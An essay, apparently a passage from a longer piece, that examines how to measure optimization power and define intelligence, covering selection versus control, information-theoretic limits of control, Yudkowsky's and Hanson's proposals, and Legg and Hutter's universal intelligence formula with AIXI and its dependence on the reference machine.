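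The optimization power of selection is also easier to measure, because all the candidates are available and you can compare the final choice with a random one. The missile's alternatives are flights that never took place, so you have to decide what an unguided missile would have done, which raises the problems with baselines again.

Demski relates selection and control through the time and resources that testing takes. If tests take none, exhaustive search is enough. The more each test takes, the harder you have to think about what to test next. If you can't test at all, you have to produce a single good option, which is pure control. Choosing the next test, which the cleverer thief does better, is itself a small control problem, since you can't recover the resources used on a bad one.

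The effort that testing takes doesn't define the distinction between selection and control, however. A thermostat with perfect information about the temperature is still a controller. Demski also considered whether selection is the kind of optimization where only the end result matters, but he counts natural selection as selection even though it runs live, more like a controller. He ended up "still somewhat confused" and suggested that the two terms might describe ways of analyzing a thing more than kinds of things. For example, a chess program can be analyzed as a controller within the game, where it can't take moves back, and as a selection process when it chooses a move, because it compares many possible continuations.

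### Trying things in a model

The chess program gets around the one-path limit by trying moves, including bad ones, in a model. *Control vs Selection*, a later post that builds on Demski's, notes that much of selection can take place in the optimizer's mind, as when people compare blueprints before building a house. A thief with an exact model of the lock could test all 10,000 settings on the model and then turn the real dials once. This is still a search through 10,000 settings, but it uses computation in place of real tries, which usually takes fewer resources and is much less likely to get the thief caught.

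How well this works depends on the model. Demski points out that you can judge such a system by how good its choices are according to its own model or by their actual results. A commenter added that if the model is wrong enough, a system may search hard for good plans and still optimize nothing in the world.

The loss can be large even with a fairly good model. Suppose the quality of possible designs follows a bell curve. If you build and test 1,000 of them, the best will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean on average. If you instead use a model whose predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality (1 would be perfect and 0 useless) and build only the design it ranks first out of 1,000, that design will be about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean on average. Building and testing 12 random designs and picking the best would do about as well. For bridges, though, running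 a computer model 1,000 times costs much less than building 12 designs.

### How much an observation is worth

A controller can also save tries by looking at the system before it acts. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), found a limit to how much this can help. They measure a controller's effect by how much it lowers the system's entropy. A system that is equally likely to be in any of eight states has 3 bits of entropy, and one whose state is certain has none. *Open-loop* control acts without looking at the system, while *closed-loop* control looks first. The limit is

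ΔH<sub>closed</sub> ≤ ΔH<sub>open</sub> + I

where ΔH<sub>closed</sub> is how much entropy the controller removes when it looks, ΔH<sub>open</sub> is the most it could remove without looking, and I is how many bits of information the observation gives about the system's state. Each observed bit therefore lets the controller remove at most one more bit of entropy.

Their simplest example is a system that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a controller that can flip it or leave it alone. If the controller doesn't observe the system, neither action makes the result more predictable. If it observes the system and flips it only when it is 1, the result is always 0, so one bit of observation has removed one bit of entropy. If its sensor is wrong 11% of the time, the observation provides only about half a bit of information, and the controller can remove only that much entropy. But if the controller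 also had a reset button that set the system to 0 from either state, it wouldn't need to observe the system.

This limit is easy to overinterpret. Imagine a box with two buttons and ten coins, each randomly heads or tails. One button turns every coin to heads and the other does nothing, but you don't know which is which. There are 11 bits of entropy in total, 10 for the coins and 1 for the buttons. If you press a button without looking, it works half the time, so you remove 5 bits on average. If you first find out which button works, you remove 10, so observing one bit lets you remove 5 more bits on average.

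The limit still holds because ΔH<sub>open</sub> is the most entropy that a single action could remove from any starting distribution, not the 5 bits you would remove by pressing blindly in your actual situation. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer paper by Touchette and Lloyd, gives this definition. The possible starting distributions include the case where you already know the left button works, and pressing it then removes 10 bits. The ceiling is therefore 11 bits.

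*Proof Explained*, a plain-language walkthrough of the theorem, uses the limit in reverse. If a controller removes more entropy than any blind policy could, you can conclude that its actions carry information about its surroundings. You can learn more about how a process works from this kind of evidence than from the number of bits it scored.

However, removing entropy is not the same as optimizing. A controller that always forces Armstrong's eight-state system into its worst state removes 3 bits of entropy but scores zero bits of optimization power. A controller that keeps the system in its best state, where it already was, removes no entropy but scores 3 bits if the system would otherwise have drifted into a random state. Some goals, such as shuffling cards, call for more entropy, and Touchette and Lloyd mention mixing as a case where a controller might aim to increase it.

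*Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* explains that, by the second law of thermodynamics, an optimizer can lower the entropy of part of the world but not of the whole. For example, a refrigerator cools the milk inside it but warms the kitchen. That warming affects the refrigerator's measured optimization power only if the preference ordering takes the kitchen into account.

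### A million bits from a password

In 2023 Wentworth asked whether a similar limit applies to optimization itself, or whether observing one more bit could ever allow more than one more bit of optimization. For this question he measured optimization by how much an onlooker would learn about the controller's goal from the outcome. A controller that can bring about any of 1,024 outcomes at will has 10 bits of optimization.

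He first conjectured that the answer was no, and then found a counterexample with help from a commenter. Suppose a machine will store any message of a million bits, but only if you also enter the correct 50-bit password. If you don't know the password, you will almost never get anything stored, and your score is about a billionth of a bit. If you do, it is about a million bits. Fifty bits of observation have bought a million bits of optimization. In smaller examples, one observed bit roughly doubles the score, and Wentworth guessed that this was about the most it could do. (The guess needs an exception for cases like the flip-or-leave controller, which goes from zero bits to one.)

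In one sense, an observed bit is still worth at most one bit, because observing k bits can multiply a controller's chance of success by at most 2<sup>k</sup>. A controller that can't observe anything could guess those k bits. It would guess right once in 2<sup>k</sup> attempts, and would then do just as well. Observing the password reaches this bound, since it raises the chance of success from one in 2<sup>50</sup> to certainty. The bound doesn't limit how much the controller can do after logging in.

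Some readers thought the million bits shouldn't all be credited to the password. One compared it to stealing the account details of the top player in an online game. The thief gets everything someone else built up, but still needs to know how the game works. This is the old difficulty of separating a process from its resources, but the original conjecture still fails, because it was only about how much one more bit of observation can change when everything else is already in place.

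### Prediction takes computation

Jacob Cannell argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that an agent's power is limited by how much computation it has and how efficiently it uses it. His premise is that an observation is only useful if you can work out what to do about it. He measures power by the mutual information between the actions an agent could take now and what it could observe later, which is close to Wentworth's measure. In his view, an agent can only have a lot of this power if it can predict where its actions will lead. That requires a good model of the world, and learning such a model from observations takes a lot of computation.

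One of Cannell's examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Yudkowsky had cited it as a sign of how quickly software can overtake people, because it passed all human knowledge of the game after about a day. Cannell replies that it ran on 5,000 specialized processors and played far more games than a human expert could in a lifetime. He adds that the world of Go is so simple that a tiny program can predict it exactly. Simulating AlphaZero's practice games therefore took little computation and was perfectly accurate, which isn't true of simulated practice for most things people do.

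The argument is too strong as stated. If you copy a million random digits onto a disk, your action has high mutual information with the disk's future contents, but the only prediction you need is that the disk will keep what you write. Trial and error also reaches improbable outcomes without predicting anything. A controller may need very little computation when it acts, because someone did the computation earlier. Demski suspects, but isn't sure, that guided missiles mostly follow formulas engineers worked out in advance.

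Cannell's argument is stronger for tasks where the consequences are hard to foresee and real trials take a lot of time or resources. These tasks require computation at some point, whether you do it yourself or inherit the results. But he doesn't derive how much computation a given number of bits requires, and the amount probably varies as much as the number of tries does. Modern encryption is an extreme case. The design of a good cipher is public, so an attacker has a perfect model of it and can test keys on a private computer without touching the real system. With a 128-bit key, that still leaves about 10<sup>38</sup> keys to try, because nobody has found a way to use the design to tell when a guess is partly right.

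## Intelligence as efficient optimization across domains

The two thieves who listen for clicks score the same number of bits, so we can tell that one is cleverer only by counting their tries. Yudkowsky included this kind of efficiency when he proposed defining intelligence as *efficient cross-domain optimization* in October 2008, the day after he explained how to measure optimization power. He claimed that this phrase is necessary and sufficient for what a wise person should mean by "intelligence".

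Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, built the definition in three steps. He started with optimization power and then added range. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Finally, he added efficiency, because natural selection also works across many domains but human engineers work faster and with less computation. By this definition, a system becomes more intelligent when it hits narrower targets, with less computation, using strategies that work in more domains. He didn't say how to weigh these against each other, for example when a system starts to hit narrower targets but in fewer domains.

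### What each word rules out

The word *optimization* rules out things that merely have large effects. An asteroid that hit the Earth would do enormous damage, but it isn't steering toward it. Yudkowsky wrote that, with enough warning, a can of black paint could deflect the asteroid, and it would do nothing to get back on course. A tiger, by contrast, follows you if you run and waits under the tree if you climb one.

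The *cross-domain* requirement rules out both the tiger, which has no defense against poisoned meat, and Deep Blue. Deep Blue beat Kasparov within the rules of chess, but if Kasparov had been free to win by any means, he could have kicked the computer off the table. Deep Blue could not have foreseen or resisted this, even though it takes far less optimization than playing good chess.

Range is a matter of degree, since the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a method that does well on every possible problem. Yudkowsky described the human domain as roughly the simpler processes in orderly universes, and said that even there we are better at throwing spears than at writing computer programs. Toby, who had raised the ten million identical bits, asked him which set of domains he meant and whether he could work out one example of a system's intelligence, as opposed to its optimization power. Nobody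 in the thread did. The missing example matters because there is no agreed way to count domains, and if every chess opening counts as one, Deep Blue covers hundreds.

*Efficient* rules out success that comes from having more resources. In Yudkowsky's example, a better general can win with fewer troops. Exhaustive search on a large enough computer would play perfect chess, but it would use so much computation that it would count as having little intelligence under this definition.

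Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used. He also mentioned an alternative, which readers have understood in two opposite ways. *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a LessWrong page for rereading the post, quotes a summary that describes it as dividing by the prior optimization that had to go into the system, so the years of programming behind Deep Blue would lower its score. Yudkowsky's own wording is that one might measure how much prior cognitive optimization it would take to get the same result with equal or fewer resources. That seems to raise the score of a system that is hard to match, however much work went into it. Nearly all of the later argument was about dividing by resources.

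### Eight criteria and some rival definitions

Shane Legg collected 71 definitions of intelligence. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky dismissed the 53 from dictionaries and psychologists as black boxes with human parts inside, but he found some close to his own among the 18 from AI researchers. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. This definition includes efficiency but doesn't require a wide range of domains, so a very good chess program could qualify. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, two pioneers of AI, defined intelligence as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in a search space that looks immense to observers beforehand. Deep Blue qualifies under this definition too. Legg and Hutter's own definition covers a wide range of domains but leaves out resources.

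None of these measures optimization in bits, which Yudkowsky thought was the main thing his version added. He listed eight things he wanted from a definition:

- It should separate form from function. The Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, doesn't. Anything indistinguishable from a bird must be able to fly, but knowing this won't help you build an airplane.
- It should give a quantity and not only a yes or no.
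- It should not be parochial to humans. An IQ test is, much as a "Fly-Q" test based on the average pigeon would have been for the Wright brothers.
- It should allow comparisons between systems that want different things.
- It should let an observer recognize intelligence without assuming in advance what the system wants, or that it has consistent wants at all.
- It should respect creative shortcuts. In real life, plucking the opponent's queen off the board is not illegal.
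- Ideally, some practical test should measure it.
- It should rate a system very highly if it can build a Dyson sphere, and not very highly if it couldn't build a wooden wagon even with hands and the wish to do so.

Yudkowsky gave up on the practical test because it conflicts with some of the other criteria. A test has a fixed goal and fixed rules, whereas he wanted to compare systems with different goals and to give credit for getting around the rules. The last criterion goes back to a panel where the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that no machine could be intelligent. Yudkowsky asked whether that included a program that rewrote itself, flew to Alpha Centauri and built a Dyson sphere. Yudkowsky thought a definition that excluded such a program no longer captured what people care about.

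The list is sensible, but it gives no criterion for settling disagreements about degree. Most people can agree about Dyson spheres and wagons, but it is harder to compare two systems that can both do a fair amount using different resources.

### Does more intelligence bring more bits by definition?

Written out in steps, the argument that intelligence scales with optimization power runs like this:

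1. A system's optimization power on a task is the number of bits that its outcome scores.
2. One system is more intelligent than another if it uses the same resources to reach outcomes that rank higher, across many domains.
3. If one outcome ranks higher than another, fewer outcomes are at least as good as it is, so chance would do that well less often.
4. Therefore, with equal resources, the more intelligent system reaches less probable outcomes.

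The claim about ranking is simple arithmetic, as long as both systems face the same task with the same ordering and baseline. (If chance could never produce the lower outcome or anything between the two, the two systems score the same.) The phrase "across many domains" is more problematic. A pocket calculator multiplies large numbers better than a mathematician does, in less time and with less energy, yet hardly anyone would call it more intelligent. So the most we can conclude is that the more intelligent system does better on most tasks, or on some average over them, but not necessarily on every task. The definition doesn't specify which average to use.

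With that repair, the conclusion follows from the definition. If we call a system more intelligent because it gets more bits from the same resources, we can't then discover by studying minds that more intelligent systems do so.

In 2013, Yudkowsky described efficient cross-domain optimization as part of his own theory of intelligence, not part of the question the theory was meant to answer. He compared the situation to early scientists asking why fire is hot. If asked what they mean by "fire", they should point to the bright, hot stuff coming out of the burning sticks. They shouldn't answer that fire is the release of phlogiston (a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off), because that is their theory. Similarly, to pose the question about intelligence, he preferred to point at the "smartish stuff coming out of brains" that lets people play chess, price bonds and work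 out gravity.

If "intelligence" means whatever Yudkowsky was pointing at, the claim that it is efficient optimization across domains can be false. One could test the claim by giving people whom others judge to be clever the same time and tools as everyone else on unfamiliar tasks, and seeing whether they get rarer results. Whether efficiency in one domain tends to go with efficiency in others is also a factual question. If it didn't, the definition would still make sense, but it wouldn't describe anything of much interest. Why humans are efficient is a factual question too. Yudkowsky thought it was because we can abstract over a search space instead of testing its members one by one, and he said explicitly that this was a hypothesis and not part of the definition.

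He also doubted that the definition was suited to studying how fast intelligence might grow. The historical record contains little about how narrow a target anyone hit, and he thought it might be wiser to reason about observable quantities.

### Hanson's production function

Robin Hanson replied to the definition that simply dividing by the resources used "makes little sense". He proposed a *production function* instead, which in economics gives the output for each combination of inputs, such as the number of loaves a bakery can make with a given number of bakers and ovens. If the bakery has only one oven, the tenth baker adds very little, so the number of loaves per baker falls even though no baker has become worse at baking.

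Blind search is an even clearer case. One random try scores 1.44 bits on average, and the best of a million tries scores 20.8. Dividing by the number of tries gives 1.44 bits per try for the short search and about 0.00002 for the long one, so the same method appears about 70,000 times less intelligent when it runs longer.

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky agreed that dividing optimization power by resources was a very naive method. In his example, one mind gets 40 bits of optimization from a trillion computing operations, and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, in the same domain and with the same preferences. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he doubted that they were equally well designed and guessed that the 80-bit mind was probably better.

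The arithmetic of blind search supports his guess. An 80-bit result takes blind search 2<sup>40</sup> (about 1.1 trillion) times as many tries as a 40-bit result. If each try took only one operation, which is a very generous assumption, a trillion operations would give blind search 40.7 bits on average, slightly more than the 40-bit mind got. Two trillion would give it 41.7 bits, 38 fewer than the 80-bit mind got. The ratio therefore gives the same score to a mind that may be no better than guessing and to one that is certainly far better.

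But the factor of 2<sup>40</sup> does not measure how much more intelligent the 80-bit mind is. Suppose a lock has eight ten-digit dials, each of which clicks when it is set correctly, and a thief solves them from left to right. The first four are right after at most 40 tries, and all eight after at most 80. If we rank settings by how many dials are right, counting from the left, these results are worth 13.3 and 26.6 bits. Blind search would need 10,000 times as many tries for the better result, but the thief only has to work twice as long. So we can't tell from two scores reached with different numbers of tries whether they came from two different minds or from one mind with more time.

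Hanson wanted to use the production function to study partial derivatives, the rates at which output rises when one input increases and the others stay fixed. Yudkowsky asked whether this was really less naive, since a partial derivative also divides output by resources, only in small amounts. That is true, but a partial derivative describes one point on the curve, and Hanson was proposing to keep the whole curve. In blind search, for example, the average gain per try over a million tries is about 14 times what the next try will add, so someone who knows only the average will badly overestimate the value of searching longer.

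### What economists take for granted

Yudkowsky had better objections than that one. Production functions work well when inputs and outputs are fungible, meaning that one unit is as good as another. Loaves of bread and hours of computing time are fungible, but ideas mostly aren't. A second copy of a file adds almost nothing if you already have the first. If someone draws on a thousand unique memories to write one unique essay, it is hard to measure either the input or the output.

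Economists usually combine different kinds of things by adding up their market prices. Yudkowsky objected that this relies on hedge funds to value them, and that a society with stupid hedge funds will have stupid prices. An economy's own prices also can't be used to measure its intelligence, because a more capable economy might value its resources quite differently.

The same problem comes up inside a single mind. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that an efficient mind balances its resources, so that it could gain nothing by moving a little computing power from one task to another. If you know that a mind is balanced, you can infer the value of each resource from how the mind uses it. But suppose you see a mind give up one unit of memory for two units of processing. Memory may be worth twice as much as processing, or the mind may be twice as bad at using processing as at using memory.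 You can't tell which without first assuming how intelligent the mind is, which is what you wanted to measure.

Hanson said that the hard part of his proposal was grouping many different tasks and inputs into a few kinds, and then deciding which inputs or features count as the system's intelligence. He thought it was difficult even to study how people's output varies with their IQ, as researchers have done, and he did not know how to extend such studies to arbitrary systems. Yudkowsky added that figures on the market value of IQ cover only the differences between humans, and asked how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund.

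Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had a numerical measure of intelligence. Hanson seems right that dividing by resources is misleading, and Yudkowsky seems right that a production function doesn't specify which part of it is intelligence. Yudkowsky eventually admitted that "divide by total resources" was handwaving, a way of telling people to pay attention to resources. He had an ordering based on better performance with the same resources, and he said he might have to be content with a *partial* ordering, which leaves some pairs unranked. A partial ordering can sometimes show that one mind is more intelligent than another, but never by how much, so he gave up the quantity he had asked for in his list of criteria.

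### Two curves that cross

Pairs that a partial ordering can't rank are easy to construct. Suppose two people are each trying to fold a paper airplane that flies as far as possible, and the only limited resource is the number of planes they may fold. One is an expert who knows from experience which designs make up roughly the best millionth of all designs (20 bits), but picks among them at random. The other starts with no knowledge but studies each flight, and gains one bit for every ten planes.

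| Planes folded | Expert's average bits | Learner's bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.2 | 1 |
| 100 | 27.5 | 10 |
| 290 | 29.0 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 30.8 | 100 |

The expert gets more bits than the learner if each folds fewer than about 290 planes, and the learner gets more if each folds more than that. On a graph of bits against planes folded, the expert's curve starts high and soon flattens, while the learner's is a straight line that starts near zero and crosses it. Which of them is more intelligent by Yudkowsky's definition therefore depends on how many planes they may fold.

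Dividing the bits by the number of planes folded doesn't improve the comparison. If both people fold the same number of planes, their order stays the same. If they fold different numbers, the result can mislead. An expert who folds ten planes gets 2.4 bits per plane and a learner who folds a thousand gets 0.1, so the expert seems far ahead. But if the expert also folded a thousand planes, they would get less than a third of the learner's bits.

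A commenter under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* also pointed out that we don't know what the 40-bit and 80-bit minds would do with each other's budgets. The commenter doubted that a human mind would work even slightly better with ten times the memory, which might overwhelm it, or that it would work at all with half its computing resources. The commenter suggested counting scalability, the ability to use more resources when they become available, as one dimension of intelligence. The learner is more scalable than the expert. But scalability is of little use to someone who gets only ten tries at a dangerous task, so it is only one consideration among several.

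Averaging over budgets would give a complete ranking, but the ranking would depend on how much weight each budget gets. If budgets of ten and a thousand planes count equally, the learner ranks higher, with 50.5 bits to the expert's 27.5. If the ten-plane budget gets 95% of the weight, the expert ranks higher, with about 24.5 bits to the learner's 6. The definition gives no reason to prefer one set of weights.

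Comparing systems across domains raises the same difficulty as comparing them across budgets. If a more intelligent system has to do at least as well in every domain, neither humans nor Deep Blue rank higher, because Deep Blue is better at chess and humans are better in many other domains. To rank humans higher, as Yudkowsky wanted, one has to let success in many domains outweigh failure in one, which again requires weights.

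### Intelligence as a function from resources to power

Similar questions came up in the comments on *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’*, where Muehlhauser asked for feedback on a paper he had written with Anna Salamon. The paper adopted Yudkowsky's definition, which divides optimization power by resources. One commenter remarked that many agents can gain optimization power without any innovation if they are given more money or computer hardware. Improving the function that turns resources into optimization power does take innovation, and the commenter thought "intelligence" was meant to capture this function. The commenter sided with Hanson on the function's shape, because a person who receives so much money that more of it hardly helps has not become less intelligent.

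Someone replied that Yudkowsky counts only the resources a task needs. If you can solve a problem for five dollars, you can still solve it for five dollars when you're given a million. The commenter accepted this, but the reply only covers resources that go unused. Blind search uses all of its million tries and gets less and less from each.

Treating intelligence as the whole function seems the best way to keep what was right in the definition. It preserves Yudkowsky's point that success with more resources need not show more intelligence, and it doesn't penalize a system for continuing to work as returns diminish. It also explains why no single number can measure intelligence, since two systems' functions can cross. It doesn't settle where the system ends and its resources begin.

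Another commenter in the thread thought this boundary was essential. If all resources counted, bacteria might be smarter than humans, because they accomplish much less but also use much less. Nor could an AI become more intelligent by adding hardware, which is arguably its biggest advantage over us. The commenter therefore separated *internal* resources, such as a larger brain, from *external* ones, such as a larger bank account. External resources change which actions an agent can take, while internal ones change only how well it chooses among them. Intelligence would then be an agent's optimization power with the set of available actions held fixed. Someone who solves a puzzle by bribing whoever is in charge of it isn't more intelligent than someone who can't afford the bribe. A precise definition would also hold observations fixed, so that a sighted person doesn't count as more intelligent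 than a blind one.

This works well for the bribe, but it changes the definition a lot. Computation is now internal and so isn't measured, which means a vast machine that chooses its moves by exhaustive search counts as highly intelligent. Yudkowsky required the opposite when he described intelligence as computationally frugal.

The boundary is also not very sharp. A third participant asked whether hands are an external resource for a brain, since without them you would do worse even at problems unrelated to hands because you couldn't take notes. The participant then imagined a fair contest in which an AI gets a human body, human eyes and ears, and a silicon brain that runs on blood sugar and uses about 20 watts, like a human brain. But if the AI failed to keep the body breathing, it would soon die and solve very few problems. The participant despaired of attaching a number to anything so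 dependent on context.

Other readers wanted to drop the word "efficient". One argued that it is up to an intelligent system to decide how efficiently to solve a problem, since it might be solving several at once in a way that looks wasteful if you consider only one of them. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* made this argument more generally. Something is a resource only if you could have used it for another goal. Once you count everything an agent wants, there is no other goal to save resources for, so it makes no sense to ask how efficiently the agent serves all its goals together. This is a good reason for an agent not to care about efficiency for its own sake, but an observer can still ask what a different agent would have achieved with the same means.

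Suppose an AI's owners double the number of its processors and its results improve. Whether it has become more intelligent depends on whether the processors count as an input or as part of the AI, although its behavior is the same either way. If they are an input, the AI has moved further along the same curve of results against resources and is no more intelligent than before. If they are part of the AI, it now gets more from each hour of work, so its whole curve has risen and it has become more intelligent.

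## Intelligence as success across many environments

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By this definition, an AI that achieves more after its owners add processors has become more intelligent, whether the processors count as part of the AI or as resources it uses. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) turned the definition into a formula that gives every agent a single number. The formula leaves out resources, but unlike Yudkowsky's definition, it specifies how much each environment counts.

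### The formula

An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess earns a dollar. A policy is a rule for choosing actions given everything that has happened so far. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a better agent will notice and change its guess. The agent needs no instructions because it learns the goal from the rewards, as a dog learns from treats.

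The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub>(π)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer program could simulate, including those that involve chance. V<sub>μ</sub>(π) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes 5 bits to describe has a weight of 1/32 and one that takes 15 bits has a weight of 1/32,768.

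There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they consider it intelligent to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence (Occam's razor). Someone continuing the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, even though the formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that expects simple patterns scores well under these weights. The weight depends on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. An environment with very intricate observations is complex but easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

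Deep Blue scores very low by this measure because chess is only one environment, and not an especially simple one. Legg and Hutter show that a very simple agent can score higher. The agent keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, usually repeats the best one, and acts at random a tenth of the time. Legg and Hutter weren't sure how well a human would do outside very simple environments, since much of the brain is specialized for processing input from the human senses.

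### AIXI

AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had described several years earlier, gets the highest possible score. At each step, AIXI considers every environment that fits what it has observed so far and gives each one a starting weight of 2<sup>−K</sup>. It then calculates the expected future reward of every possible course of action and takes the first step of the best one. This maximizes the same weighted average of rewards that defines the score, so no other agent can score higher.

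Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter present their formula as a definition rather than a practical test, which would have to sample environments and approximate K. AIXI still serves as a theoretical limit. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, places it at the far end of a continuous scale of intelligence that runs through human-level and superhuman AI.

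### When the weights change

Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while agent B earns 0.5 in both.

| Agent | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score with weights 1/2 and 1/4 | Score with weights 1/4 and 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.275 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

If the first environment has a one-bit program and the second a two-bit program, A is more intelligent. Swapping the lengths makes B more intelligent, even though neither agent has changed.

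Program lengths depend on the *reference machine*, the idealized computer that runs the programs. For example, a chess environment takes one word to describe in a programming language with a built-in command for playing chess, and perhaps several pages in a language without one. This dependence matters for the score because each environment is weighted by 2<sup>−K</sup>, so a difference of 20 bits in K changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. It hardly matters for most other uses of Kolmogorov complexity. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs through a translator, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of a translator, which is negligible for a very long string.

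Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that without some such restriction a single environment can dominate the score. For any environment, one can build a machine on which the one-digit program "1" runs that environment and every other program begins with twenty zeros. That environment then has a weight of one half, and all the others together have less than a millionth. If the chosen environment is chess, the score depends almost entirely on chess ability, and Deep Blue counts as more intelligent than nearly every human.

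AIXI's ranking also depends on the choice of reference machine, which determines how much weight each environment gets. One can design an environment that gives AIXI no reward for its first thousand steps and gives some other agent the full reward. If agents are scored with a new machine that gives this environment enough weight, the other agent can outscore AIXI, because AIXI still chooses its actions using the old machine's weights.

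### An AIXI that never looks

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, went further by giving AIXI itself a bad machine. For any computable policy, they constructed a "dogmatic prior" that gives a great deal of weight to one particular environment. That environment behaves just like the usual mixture of environments while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it.

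Suppose AIXI assigns 99% probability to being in the punishing environment. Departing from the policy is worth at most about 0.01, since there is only a 1% chance of getting any reward afterward. If AIXI expects more reward than that from obeying, it obeys and never learns that the punishment isn't real, because only disobeying could reveal this. In a task that rewards predicting the next binary digit, for example, AIXI could keep following a policy that is right a third of the time and do worse than an agent that flips a coin.

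As a result, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can have an intelligence score as close as you like to the minimum when the score is defined with a different machine. Any policy that a program can carry out, including doing nothing, can also score as close as you like to the maximum, given a suitable choice of machine. Hutter, who invented AIXI, concluded with Leike that it is a "relative theory".

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of "natural" that would rule them out. Markus Müller tried to define it by how easily universal machines can simulate one another, and found that his method had no stable solution. One could instead admit only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but somebody would have to choose the standard, and the rule could still admit dogmatic machines. In the example with 99%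 certainty, running ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine takes only seven extra bits. The translator in the other direction has to include the dogmatic policy, but a policy of doing nothing adds very little to its length.

Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than it thinks worthwhile. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, where the agent picks one of its hypotheses at random and acts for a while as if it were true. This helps an agent escape a dogma. But Leike and Hutter warn that one such method takes exploratory actions that the agent itself expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Extra exploration also changes only the agent, and any given agent's score still depends on whose weights one uses.

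Hibbard doubted that simple environments deserve the most weight. He argued that Occam's razor applies to answers, while the programs here are questions. A longer program is usually a harder question, which should arguably count for more. Longer programs can't keep counting for more when there are infinitely many environments, because the weights must eventually shrink toward zero for their total to be finite. He therefore tried a finite set in which all environments of the same size counted equally. If those environments never return to an earlier state, every agent gets the same score, much as in the no-free-lunch theorems.

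His final suggestion was to write the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations and to limit their length. This gives more weight to environments that resemble the physical world, where similar situations tend to have similar results. He seems right that useful weights have to draw on some knowledge of our world, though that makes the measure less universal than its name suggests.

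Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, gives up neutrality altogether and uses a language model as the reference machine. Test-takers must give the next items in a sequence, and a pattern counts as simple if the language model assigns its description a high probability and can work it out quickly. "The kings and queens of England" is then a short program, although a bare Turing machine would need the whole list. Twelve language models took the test and tended to do worse on items with a higher calculated difficulty (rank correlation −0.79). This is progress toward a usable test, but its measure of simplicity comes from human culture, so an intelligent alien might find the kings of England as arbitrary as we would find a list of random digits.

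### A higher score with fewer bits

Even with the machine fixed, intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense doesn't always rise with optimization power. With weights of 1/2 and 1/4 on the two environments, agent A is again more intelligent than agent B. Suppose both earn their rewards every time and the baseline is an agent that acts at random. In the first environment, the random agent would earn at least 0.9 one time in 8 and at least 0.5 half the time, so A gets 3 bits of optimization power and B gets 1. In the second, it would earn at least 0.1 half the time but at least 0.5 only one time in 1,024, so A gets 1 bit and B gets 10.

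B has more bits than A in total, 11 to 4, and still has more if we weight the bits as Legg and Hutter weight rewards, 3 to 1.75. The score and the bits rank the agents differently because the score measures how much reward an agent gets, while bits measure how rarely chance would do as well. If A did at least as well as B in both environments, and the rewards were still certain, A could not be behind B on either measure.

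Luck can also give a less intelligent agent more optimization power. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" You get the note if you say yes and lose it if you say no. By the thirteenth note, any sensible person would say yes, but this time the man shoots anyone who does. Someone too dim to have noticed the pattern might say no and live. If the ordering of outcomes puts staying alive first, the survivor has the better outcome and therefore more bits of optimization power. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the more intelligent answer, because their score measures how well an agent can expect to do over all environments, and in most environments that begin like this, saying yes doesn't get the agent shot.

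### Leaving resources out

The formula does not account for how an agent chooses its actions. With a large enough computer, a program could simulate every fairly short environment program and every sequence of actions in it, and would score nearly as high as AIXI. It would rank above a much faster agent that did slightly worse. So exhaustive search can count as highly intelligent by this measure, whereas Yudkowsky's definition would give it a lower score because of the computation it uses.

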